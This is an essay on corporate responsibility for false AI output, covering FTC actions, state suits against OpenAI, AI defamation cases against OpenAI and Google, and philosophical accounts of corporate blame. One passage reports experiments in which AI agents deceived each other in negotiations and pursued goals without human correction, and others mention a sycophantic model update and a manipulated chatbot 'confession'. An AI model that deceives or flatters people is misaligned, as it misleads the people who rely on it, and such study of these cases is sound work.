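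In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. The announcement first says that the investigation found deceptive claims, then says more cautiously that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The second statement does not specify how inaccurate the figures were or whether anyone at Pieces knew.

Pieces paid nothing, denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain its metrics clearly or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. This seems a sensible remedy for a dispute about a number, since a company that measured its rate properly can comply easily. But the settlement is poor evidence that Pieces was indifferent to truth, because a company that had counted carefully,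 using a narrow definition of "severe", could have ended up with the same settlement.

Companies also settle because fighting a case costs more, so agreeing to a remedy is not an admission of wrongdoing. Even losing such a case would not show that a company lied or bullshitted. The FTC's usual test is whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers in a way that affects their decisions, and an honest mistake can do that. To judge the company's attitude, we have to look at details such as whether it ran any tests and what it left out.

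### Enforcement in 2026

*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) finds that US enforcement against misleading claims about AI has not softened since the FTC announced a group of such cases in September 2024. In a 2026 settlement, the startup Air AI and its owners accepted a ban on selling business opportunities after the FTC accused them of deceiving small businesses about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the $18 million judgment was largely suspended because they could not pay, and that the operators would pay $50,000. In another action, against CMG, proposed orders would forbid the defendants from misrepresenting their marketing services, including how they collect and use voice data (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither case was mainly about whether an AI system's answers were true.

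The FTC has become less willing to act against AI products themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the agency pursues false statements about what AI can do but has curtailed enforcement over its actual capabilities. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, according to Krawiec. If the pension firm advertised nothing about accuracy, the FTC would have little reason under this approach to look at what the firm's assistant told the widow.

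### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits under their consumer protection laws. Many of their allegations concern harm to children and dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but they also accuse the company of deceiving the public. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that the risks were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, which is the clearest overlap between the complaints about safety and those about accuracy.

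California sued OpenAI in November. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

These are allegations, and they attribute several different states of mind to the company. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans", while Idaho's complaint describes the company's behaviour as "reckless". The claim that the harms were foreseeable is weaker, since it is compatible with negligence. The states may be able to win by proving only foreseeability, but that would not show that OpenAI was indifferent to truth.

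"Adequate" is also hard to assess, because OpenAI does test its models and people can disagree in good faith about how much testing is enough. The states would have a stronger argument if they could show that a specific public statement contradicted an internal document of the same date. The date matters because a company's knowledge can change quickly. During the sycophantic update of April 2025, the same reassurance to users would have been much harder to defend on the Sunday than at launch three days earlier.

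OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that outside experts review its policies and its model's behaviour, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This response answers the charge that OpenAI did nothing about safety better than the charge that it misdescribed what it did. The events the states describe may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current product is any less dangerous.

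### "Can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Suppose the pension firm puts this warning in small grey type under the box where customers enter their questions.

The warning is true, and it appears where customers may see it, unlike a clause in the terms of service. The firm can't foresee every question, so a general warning covers errors that specific warnings would miss. The customer also knows better than the firm how much depends on an answer. Someone about to retire should check what the system says about annuities, but someone who is just curious doesn't need to. Some answers are easy to check, such as a summary of a letter the customer has in front of her. A Georgia court gave some weight to ChatGPT's warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case.

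But the widow cannot easily check her answer. If she has to find and read the pension rules herself, the assistant has saved her very little work. Suppose each check takes a customer ten minutes, and forty of every thousand answers are false. Customers would spend about 167 hours checking a thousand answers, or more than four hours for each error they caught. The firm could check its answer to a common question once for everyone who asks it. When the firm could do the checking with so much less work, a warning that leaves it to customers looks more like a way to save money than like candour.

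The warning also conflicts with the advertisement. Customers who took it seriously would not treat the assistant's replies as "expert pension answers you can rely on", as the firm presumably hopes they will. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026), the FTC's July proposal says that a disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and a company can't bury it in fine print. The FTC was writing about hidden aims, not ordinary errors, but the principle seems reasonable for both, because small print that few people read does not correct a false impression created by the large print.

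Customers also learn little from the warning. "Can make mistakes" is true of an assistant that is wrong once a year and of one that is wrong half the time, so it is as hard to refute as "brilliant pension companion". The firm could print the same words whatever its tests had found, and it prints them under every answer, true or false. Suppose again that the assistant is wrong far more often about widows' and widowers' pensions than about anything else. A firm that knew this and wanted to be understood would put a specific warning on its answers to bereaved customers, with the error rate and a link to the rule. If it uses the same line everywhere instead, it withholds the most useful information it has.

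A general warning is therefore weak evidence either way. It shows that the firm knows about errors, but careful and careless firms both have reason to print it, if only because their lawyers advise it. Whether the firm checks the warning's effect and acts on what it finds is more informative. When Ana, Ben and Carla voted on the release, one of their conditions was that users would check the answers. The firm could find out whether users do this, for instance by counting how many open the link to the official rules. If it learns that only three in a hundred do, and changes neither the assistant nor the advertisement, it is relying on a safeguard it knows hardly anyone uses.

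## How do courts decide whether a company disregarded the truth?

The FTC could act against Workado without finding out what anyone there believed, but American defamation law often requires a court to examine a publisher's beliefs. When a public figure sues over a false and damaging statement, the court must decide whether the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The critic's question about the pension firm is very close to this one.

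### Serious doubts

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over minor errors in an advertisement by civil rights campaigners. The US Supreme Court held that a public official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only by proving "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false, or with "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". It doesn't require ill will. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The justices feared that people would stop criticizing officials if they had to pay for every honest mistake.

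*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) defined "reckless disregard" of the truth more narrowly than Frankfurt defined bullshit. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's accusations against a deputy sheriff without checking them. The Court held that this did not amount to reckless disregard. The deputy had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of what he was publishing. But a publisher can't win just by testifying that he believed the story. A jury may infer that he had doubts if he made the story up, relied on an unverified anonymous telephone call, or published something wildly improbable.

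But a person who never wonders whether a story is true has no serious doubts about it, so a thorough bullshitter could escape liability for a plausible story that would make a worried reporter liable. The Court acknowledged the objection that its test "puts a premium on ignorance", but thought public debate needed the protection. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), it added that purposely avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice, although merely failing to investigate is not enough.

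The *Sullivan* rule remains in force. According to Techdirt's *actual malice* archive, the Supreme Court declined in 2026 to hear Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN, which might have let it overturn the rule, though Justice Clarence Thomas criticized it.

When a company is the defendant, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the plaintiff must bring the state of mind "home" to the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication. Showing that the organization itself had actual malice is not enough. This is almost the opposite of Bant's systems intentionality. If everyone at the pension firm cares about the truth but the release form leaves no room for it, Bant could still find fault with the firm's state of mind, while a court applying *Sullivan* would probably find no actual malice.

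### Doubt about a sentence and doubt about a system

Suppose a customer asks the pension assistant about a famous financial adviser, and it falsely replies that regulators banned her for fraud. Nobody at the firm read the reply before the customer did, so nobody there believed or doubted it. The test in *St. Amant* assumes that the publisher saw the story before publishing it.

The managers may still have had doubts about the assistant in general. Suppose they knew that 2 percent of its answers about named advisers contained a false accusation. If it gave 5,000 such answers a year, they should have expected about 100 of them to contain one, but any particular answer had a 98 percent chance of containing none. Like the head of Simons's construction company, the managers had only statistical knowledge. They could be almost certain that the assistant would defame somebody without having serious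 doubts about any particular answer.

Doubt about a system can become doubt about a particular sentence if the firm knows enough about where the errors occur. Suppose testers find that when the assistant accuses an adviser of a crime and can't retrieve any document that mentions the crime, the accusation is false 70 percent of the time. The managers then have reason to doubt every such accusation before the assistant makes it, and they could have the software block these accusations automatically. If they know the figure and do nothing, they are like a publisher who prints anonymous tips after learning that most of them are wrong. A court could find serious doubts here by extending *St. Amant* only slightly. No court has yet made such a finding in the American suits against OpenAI and Google.

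### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT generated text falsely accusing the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After both sides gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, ending the case without a trial.

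One of the judge's grounds, quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as communicating "actual facts", partly because ChatGPT had warned him about errors. She also held that Walters had not shown any damage he could recover for.

Her ruling on fault is more relevant to indifference to truth. Walters had argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received "would probably be false". Walters had offered evidence that OpenAI doubted the system's reliability, but Cason required something much closer to evidence that it doubted the specific statement. If "probably" means more likely than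 not, a company could know that 45 percent of its system's answers were false without having actual malice about any of them.

Walters couldn't prove negligence either. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Cason rejected his theory of negligence because it would have amounted to strict liability, and she held that without negligence there could be no actual malice. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI and so isn't an impartial source, credits the win partly to evidence that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and takes care to warn users about them.

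Walters's lawyers attacked the warnings by calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and tells it anyway (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The comparison is unfair in one way, because a gossip chooses her story and her victim, and nobody at OpenAI chose Walters. But it identifies an oddity of general disclaimers, which show that a company doubts its system yet can help the company show in court that it didn't disregard the truth.

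Cason did not decide whether an inexperienced user who had seen no warning could reasonably have believed ChatGPT. She also did not have to decide what would follow if OpenAI had learned of the false accusation and ChatGPT had then repeated it to other people. Cason is a trial judge, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with her ruling.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges that he warned Google repeatedly. In December 2023, he complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini system in February 2024, and Starbuck complained again later that month. Sonnenberg then wrote to him that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had handed in her resignation.

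Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October. They include false claims that he joined the January 2021 US Capitol riot and that he shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 is true. All of them date from after the merger, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard. The 2023 complaint therefore concerned an earlier product and different falsehoods, so it is weaker evidence than the letters.

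On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit. A Delaware claim survives at this stage if success is possible, even if not probable, and the judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Adams had not seen the letters. She reasoned that they might have listed the same 22 statements and reached people who could have corrected the statements but did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams replied that managing such a system is a team effort, and that she could not yet rule out that the legal department was responsible for policing its output.

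She also gave some weight to the allegation that Google's AI fabricates sources, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference is reasonable for a human reporter, who knows when he has invented a source, but a language model can cite an article that doesn't exist without anyone at the company knowing. Made-up sources are good evidence that the system is unreliable, but not that anyone at Google doubted a particular statement about Starbuck.

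Adams did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for this motion that it can. She also did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, since she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. Google may still win after the parties gather evidence, as OpenAI did.

### A chatbot's statements about its maker

Starbuck's complaint also relies on what Google's AI generated about itself. One output gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Another described the system as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The statement about bias would be strong evidence of malice if a Google engineer had written it in an email.

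Google argued that Starbuck could not say the system habitually produced falsehoods about him and then ask the court to believe it on these points. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed confession of bias. Adams declined to disregard either output because doing so would have required inferences in Google's favour, and because she thought the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She acknowledged that the theory was sensational.

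The law professor Eugene Volokh had already called these outputs "red herrings" on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), and doubted that they were evidence of the facts at all. He seems to be right about their value. A language model generates a statement about its own design in the same way as a statement about Starbuck's criminal record. The model could not have counted the users unless Google had connected it to the company's usage records. The exactness of the figure doesn't make it more credible, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different exact dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

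Starbuck could reply that if the accusations against him count as Google's own statements, the confession of bias should too. But a company's own statement may still be poor evidence. A press officer hired yesterday can speak for a carmaker, but we wouldn't rely on her guess about why its engineers chose a particular brake. Google's usage logs, training records and internal emails would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now seek them.

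### Keene v. Google

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the allegations of James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In late May 2025, Google's AI Overviews stated that Keene was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The system may have confused him with the suspected serial killer in the same story.

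Keene complained twice that May and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI. On 15 June 2026, about a year later, an overview again stated that he was serving life without parole, this time naming a town in North Carolina.

Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on certain subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, but he did not settle the dispute. A ruling at this stage can't establish what anyone at Google knew. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October that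 includes the 2026 statements, and Google had not responded to it by the next day.

### Notice followed by repetition

A company that has learned of a particular falsehood can no longer say it knew only about errors in general. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers had actual knowledge of them might be enough to show actual malice. Continued publication after such knowledge is probably the best evidence an outsider can collect without seeing the company's records. Its strength depends on what the company learned and what it could do about it.

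People complain about true stories as well as false ones, so a complaint doesn't prove that the company came to doubt the statement. Google's apology to Keene, if he can prove it, is better evidence than his complaints because it suggests that someone at Google accepted that the statement was wrong. A plaintiff also has to show that the system repeated roughly the same falsehood. Google's system did repeat the claim about a life sentence, but Keene is also suing over an overview from September 2026 that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". His complaints in 2025 might have made Google suspicious of anything its system generated about him, but Google could not have learned from them that this claim was false.

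Correcting an AI system can also be harder than correcting a newspaper's website. An editor can delete a false sentence, but a model generates each answer afresh and may repeat the falsehood in other words. A developer can filter the answers, change the documents that the system retrieves, or stop it from answering questions about the person. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding decision that required Starbuck to do so this early in a case. If Google tried a reasonable correction and it failed, the repetition shows little about Google's attitude. Google would find it much harder to defend doing nothing for a year if it could have blocked answers about Starbuck in an afternoon.

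Sonnenberg's role shows a weakness of looking for malice in individuals. If Starbuck's account is right, she cared about the falsehoods but could not get anyone to correct them, which would suggest that Google had no reliable way to act on an employee's concern. Yet Starbuck may lose unless he can show that somebody responsible for the output knew of the problem and disregarded it. A company could even benefit if complaints never reached the people who could act on them, although a court might regard deliberately arranging this as purposeful avoidance of the truth.

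Starbuck and Keene would have a much stronger case if they found a record showing that a responsible person read the complaint, considered a practical remedy and rejected it because accuracy didn't matter enough. When a system repeats a false statement after the company has been notified, a court has good reason to let them look for such a record.

### Recklessness in the decision to deploy

In *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 paper on criminal law, Gervais and Nay apply the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness to the decision to release an AI system, since nobody may have chosen the harmful act itself. They argue that if the person who released the system knew it could behave unpredictably and released it into a high-risk field, such as finance, healthcare or services used by children, without adequate safeguards, the release may have been reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular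 harm.

Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments on AI agents. In one, the agents kept pursuing a goal despite repeated failures and changed their strategies without human correction. In the other, agents negotiating with each other used deception to get better terms. Without inferring that the machines had guilty minds, Gervais and Nay argue that companies can less plausibly claim to be surprised by such behaviour as this evidence accumulates.

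This approach can apply even though nobody considered the false sentence, because the managers considered the release. Suppose the pension firm's managers knew that the assistant got 22 percent of questions about widows' and widowers' pensions wrong, and launched it without sending those customers to a human adviser. They would have consciously taken a large risk with people's retirement income, even though they had never heard of the widow who was given the answer 55.

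A general awareness that AI systems can be unpredictable can't be enough to make a release reckless, because every developer has it. Recklessness must depend mostly on whether the risk was unjustifiable. Without that limit, courts applying the theory would punish companies for releasing anything fallible, which is the same fault Cason found in Walters's negligence argument. Gervais and Nay accept that not every deployment is reckless. A published experiment also doesn't prove that a particular manager was aware of a risk, as recklessness requires, since she may never have read it.

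They also suggest that courts may infer guilt when a company declines to test an opaque system although suitable tests exist, citing the doctrine of wilful blindness. That doctrine is narrower than this may sound, because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate avoidance. It might cover a firm that cancelled its tests after an alarming first result, but it would not cover one that never thought of testing.

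Gervais and Nay want prosecutors to use these ideas sparingly, with criminal law as a backstop, and often prefer civil liability or penalties from regulators. They also consider new offences of creating an unjustifiable risk, which would apply even before harm occurs, but warn that broad ones could discourage innovation. Applying their approach to defamation would mean extending it, because the test in *Sullivan* and *St. Amant* concerns the publisher's attitude to the statement, not the decision to release a system.

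### Careless speech

None of these defamation cases would help the widow, because the false answer of 55 may have cost her money but did not damage anyone's reputation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such output "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small inaccuracies and oversimplifications that even experts may miss. One such error may do little harm, but they fear that together these errors will degrade science, education and the knowledge people in a democracy share.

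The term "careless speech" draws on Frankfurt's work, but it describes what a system produces, not anyone's attitude. A company whose staff care deeply about accuracy could still release a system that produces careless speech.

They propose a legal duty on providers to minimize it. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", which in AI development usually means the reference data that developers measure answers against, and design them to draw on a range of representative sources. The duty would cover general-purpose models and commercial applications built on them, so it could apply to both the pension firm and the laboratory that supplies its model. A regulator would not need to prove that anyone at either company had serious doubts.

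A general duty to tell the truth would be largely new in European law. Wachter and colleagues find few existing duties of this kind, and these are often vague and mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they find is a 2013 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. However, the court did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance, and held it responsible only once it learned of a violation. The precedent therefore supports a duty to respond to complaints better than it supports a general duty to tell the truth.

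A duty that ignores state of mind would be easier to enforce, but we would learn less about a company from whether it complied. The pension firm might breach the duty despite years of careful work, or comply only because its lawyers insisted. To accuse the firm of indifference, a critic would still need evidence of how it had treated the truth.

### Objections to a duty of truth

In the United States, such a duty would conflict with the reasoning in *Sullivan*, which protects some false statements so that people aren't afraid to make true ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals, so falsehood alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. A developer who feared liability for every error might stop its assistant from discussing politicians at all, and voters would lose accurate answers along with false ones.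 Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh recorded six days after Adams's ruling, raises the possibility that AI companies will face a wave of costly litigation.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI argued that it does when a mother sued them over her son's suicide, but a federal judge let her case go ahead (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). The Munich court that ruled against Google's AI Overviews denied such statements free speech protection, according to Security Management. Even if a program has no right to speak, its users have an interest in what they can read, so the worry about voters remains.

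Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that to remove every falsehood before release, a developer would have to compare the model's answers with an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth, which they doubt anyone could create. They also regard most technical remedies as partial. But a duty to minimize errors is weaker than a duty to eliminate them, and developers can do more now than in 2024, when Wachter and colleagues observed that models rarely expressed uncertainty. A regulator could reasonably ask why a firm had not used a method that its competitors had shown to work.

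Someone would also have to decide what counts as true. The EFF raised this objection to the FTC's policy on AI accuracy, and it is stronger against a general duty of truth, because a government could use one to punish answers it disliked. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. This fits awkwardly with their complaint that language models already treat truth as a matter of consensus, since a vote can't settle whether a drug works. An open process might work better for deciding which sources a model should consult and how it should present their disagreements.

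These objections are strongest for contested questions and much weaker when an official source settles the answer, as it does for the widow's pension age. Lawmakers could require a firm that answers such questions to check its answers against the current rules and correct reported errors within a fixed time. This would protect the widow without a general arbiter of truth, but it would do little about the slow loss of shared knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues most.

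## When is a company to blame for its indifference?

Suppose a games company sells an app that generates tall tales about local history for people to tell at parties. Some may be true, and the company doesn't care which. Nobody would blame it for this. The pension firm could run the same model with the same lack of interest in truth and deserve a good deal of blame, because the widow will act on what she reads.

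A company can also have an excuse. A small credit union might approve an assistant using its regulator's form for new products, which has no questions about errors. The credit union is then indifferent to whether the assistant's answers are true, according to the accounts that look at how an organization makes decisions. But it had good reason to trust the form, and most of the blame seems to belong to the regulator. The credit union no longer has this excuse if someone points out the gap and it carries on as before.

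### Quality of will

Many philosophers think that we blame people for their quality of will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that their actions express. The idea comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If a man treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether he slipped or didn't care that your hand was there, but you will resent him only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, indignation, guilt and similar responses "reactive attitudes".

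*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) distinguishes several views of blame. On the first, blame is only a judgment, possibly an unemotional one, that a person has shown ill will or deserves a poor moral grade. On another, it typically involves feelings such as indignation. Miranda Fricker holds that the main aim of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. The first view is the easiest to apply to a company and Fricker's is the hardest, since it is not obvious that a company can feel anything.

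If blame responds to quality of will, we can explain why indifference to truth is only sometimes blameworthy: it is blameworthy when it shows too little regard for people. A firm that invites a widow to rely on its answers, but doesn't care whether they are right, shows little regard for her. The games company doesn't disregard its customers, because they didn't come to it for the truth. The stakes matter for the same reason. A firm treats its customers worse if it doesn't care whether its assistant correctly tells them when they can retire than if it doesn't care whether the assistant attributes a joke to the right comedian.

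Blaming the firm doesn't require that it wished the widow harm, only that it lacked regard for her. But can a firm have regard for anyone? *Corporate Moral Credit* observes that people who deal with a company for a long time come to trust it and expect goodwill from it, rather than merely relying on it to act well, as they rely on a computer to function. A customer who has paid into the same pension for thirty years might well feel this way. Her expectation could be a mistake, though, since people also feel betrayed by old cars. We need a reason to think a company, unlike a car, is the right sort of thing to blame.

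### Pettit's conditions

Philip Pettit offers one in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). In his view, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if:

1. the choice is a significant one, in which the agent could do something good or bad, right or wrong;
2. the agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge which options are better; and
3. the agent has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

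A dog that eats the neighbour's rabbit fails the second condition. The pension firm seems to pass it, because a company can form a view on anything its members can put to a vote. Ana could propose that the firm not sell answers that widows can't rely on, and if the committee agreed, that would become the firm's own judgment. The release form with two questions makes this less likely, but somebody could propose a third question. Pettit's conditions concern what an agent is able to judge, whether or not it does so. Otherwise a firm could be excused for its indifference because it was too indifferent to raise the subject.

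The third condition looks harder to meet, because if Ana, Ben and Carla each control their own votes, there may be nothing left for the firm to control. Pettit answers with an analogy. When water boils in a sealed flask, a particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a particular employee puts the assistant online, but the firm's procedures ensured that someone would. The analogy works well for routine decisions, but less well for a launch that happened only because one manager insisted on it. It also shows only that control can exist at two levels at once. That isn't enough for blame, since the water isn't to blame for the cracked glass, so a defender of corporate responsibility still needs the second condition.

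Pettit adds that we may sometimes hold a group responsible before it fully meets the conditions for responsibility, much as parents do with a child, hoping that it will later meet them.

### Whether a company can feel guilty

Some philosophers think that a full moral agent needs the capacity for guilt as well as judgment and control, because otherwise it could understand an accusation without being moved by it. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, accept this requirement for the sake of argument and try to show that companies can meet it.

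Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals that is committed to profit and to protecting the environment. A competitor, B-Corp, publicly accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme's preliminary investigation suggests that the accusation may be right, and the board votes unanimously to accept responsibility. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive assessment of the damage so that it can clean up. Staff gradually become more careful, with encouragement from their colleagues. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. When a fuller investigation shows that B-Corp itself polluted the river, Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate.

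Björnsson and Hess argue that feelings matter to moral agency because of what they do. Guilt, for example, keeps a person's attention on the wrong she has done and moves her to put things right without first calculating whether she will benefit. They don't claim that Acme has feelings, but they think policies, training and promotions can do the same things in a company. They also consider the objection that guilt has to hurt, since an indignant person wants the wrongdoer to suffer a little. They reply that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own old habits, and that this disruption can take the place of pain. This is probably the least convincing part of their argument, because it is hard to see how a reorganization is unpleasant for the company itself, rather than for the people who go through it.

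A cynic can explain everything Acme does as an attempt to save its reputation, because it acts after a public outcry and publicizes its donations. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may compensate its victims because its policy is to do so when it is responsible for harm, even if it adopted the policy partly for the sake of its image. That is possible, but a case the public doesn't know about would be better evidence. Suppose the pension firm searches its records after the widow complains and finds eleven other people who received the same false answer and haven't noticed. If the firm writes to all eleven and compensates them for their losses, its regret is hard to dismiss as a performance. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes a similar standard, that a company is sincere in expressing a value only if that value guides what it says or does.

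Björnsson and Hess suggest that a company can care about something in much the same way. It must be able to recognize what is at stake, respond to it for reasons other than its own advantage, and re-examine its priorities when it finds that it has failed to respond. This helps address Cassam's claim that not caring feels like something, because a company's lack of care could simply be a lack of these dispositions. Caring in this sense also requires more than not being indifferent to truth. A firm that checks its answers only because it fears lawsuits is not indifferent to whether they are true, but it doesn't care about its customers in this sense, and it deserves less credit than a firm that does.

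The philosopher LeBar (2019) points out that this argument succeeds only if the collective itself has the relevant capacities, and not only the people in it. Acme learns how to respond to wrongdoing partly from staff who already understand guilt, so a sceptic can say that the understanding belongs to the staff and not to the company. Björnsson and Hess compare the staff to the processes inside a person's head, which also shape what she does without taking away her responsibility. But Acme's employees understand guilt on their own, which no process in a person's head does. Björnsson and Hess conclude only that if companies can have beliefs and goals of their own, they can also have an equivalent of guilt. They recognize that some readers will find corporate guilt so implausible that they reject corporate beliefs instead.

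### The case for blaming only people

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In the argument that Hasnas (2012) quotes, an agent is responsible for an act only if it originates the act in its own body, meaning one whose movements it directly controls. A company has no such body. When the pension firm launched its assistant, a manager moved her hand to sign the form and an engineer moved his to put the program online. Each of them controlled those movements and could have refused. If the firm is said to have intended the launch but its staff made the movements, no single agent both intended the act and carried it out.

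Velasquez thinks that talk of a company's intentions has some use, but that it only describes companies as if they had intentions, as we might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. In his view, the people in a company always cause what it does, so we should look for those who knowingly and freely brought about the wrong. If we can't find any, the harm was morally an accident, though the law may still make the company pay for it.

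The appeal to bodies is less persuasive than it first seems. Someone who steered a drone through a brain implant, without moving a muscle, would be just as responsible for where it flew as someone using a joystick. Responsibility seems to depend on control, and bodily movement is only the usual way of exercising it. That brings us back to Pettit's third condition, and to whether a company has any control beyond what its members have.

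Velasquez also has the practical worry that people who have blamed a company will feel they have done enough. The managers who launched the assistant can leave for better jobs while the firm issues an apology. This danger is real, as National Semiconductor showed when it accepted responsibility but denied that any individual employee was to blame. A fine may also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders who knew nothing about the launch or clerks who lose their jobs when the firm cuts costs. Hasnas even concludes that corporate moral responsibility is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance.

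These are good reasons to be careful about punishment, but they don't show that the company is innocent. Sending a father to prison harms his children, but that isn't evidence that he didn't commit the crime. A court could order the company to check its answers and compensate the widows, which would harm the clerks less than a ruinous fine. We can also blame the managers as well as the company.

### Wrongs without an author

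Pettit argues for blaming companies mainly because otherwise nobody may be answerable for some serious wrongs. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, "from top to bottom", yet the criminal case against the company and several of its employees collapsed. If each person's failing is small or excusable, their combined blame may be much less than the harm seems to call for. And if companies knew that nobody would answer for such wrongs, they would have a reason to divide up their work so that no employee knew enough to be guilty.

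In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Evil Corporations*, Crofts complains that people tend to describe the harms companies cause, many of them preventable, as accidents, tragedies or disasters, as though no responsible agent were involved. She also quotes the philosopher Stephanie Collins, who holds that a company can have a vice that none of the people with roles in it have, and can lack one that they all have.

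Garrett, in *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility*, rejects as indefensible the view that a company can bear responsibility that we cannot pass down, even in principle, to any of the people in it. Garrett also explains why the view is attractive. After a company causes harm, some people say that nobody is to blame because nobody had bad intentions, while others say that somebody must be because the harm was predictable. Blaming only the company gives each side part of what it wants.

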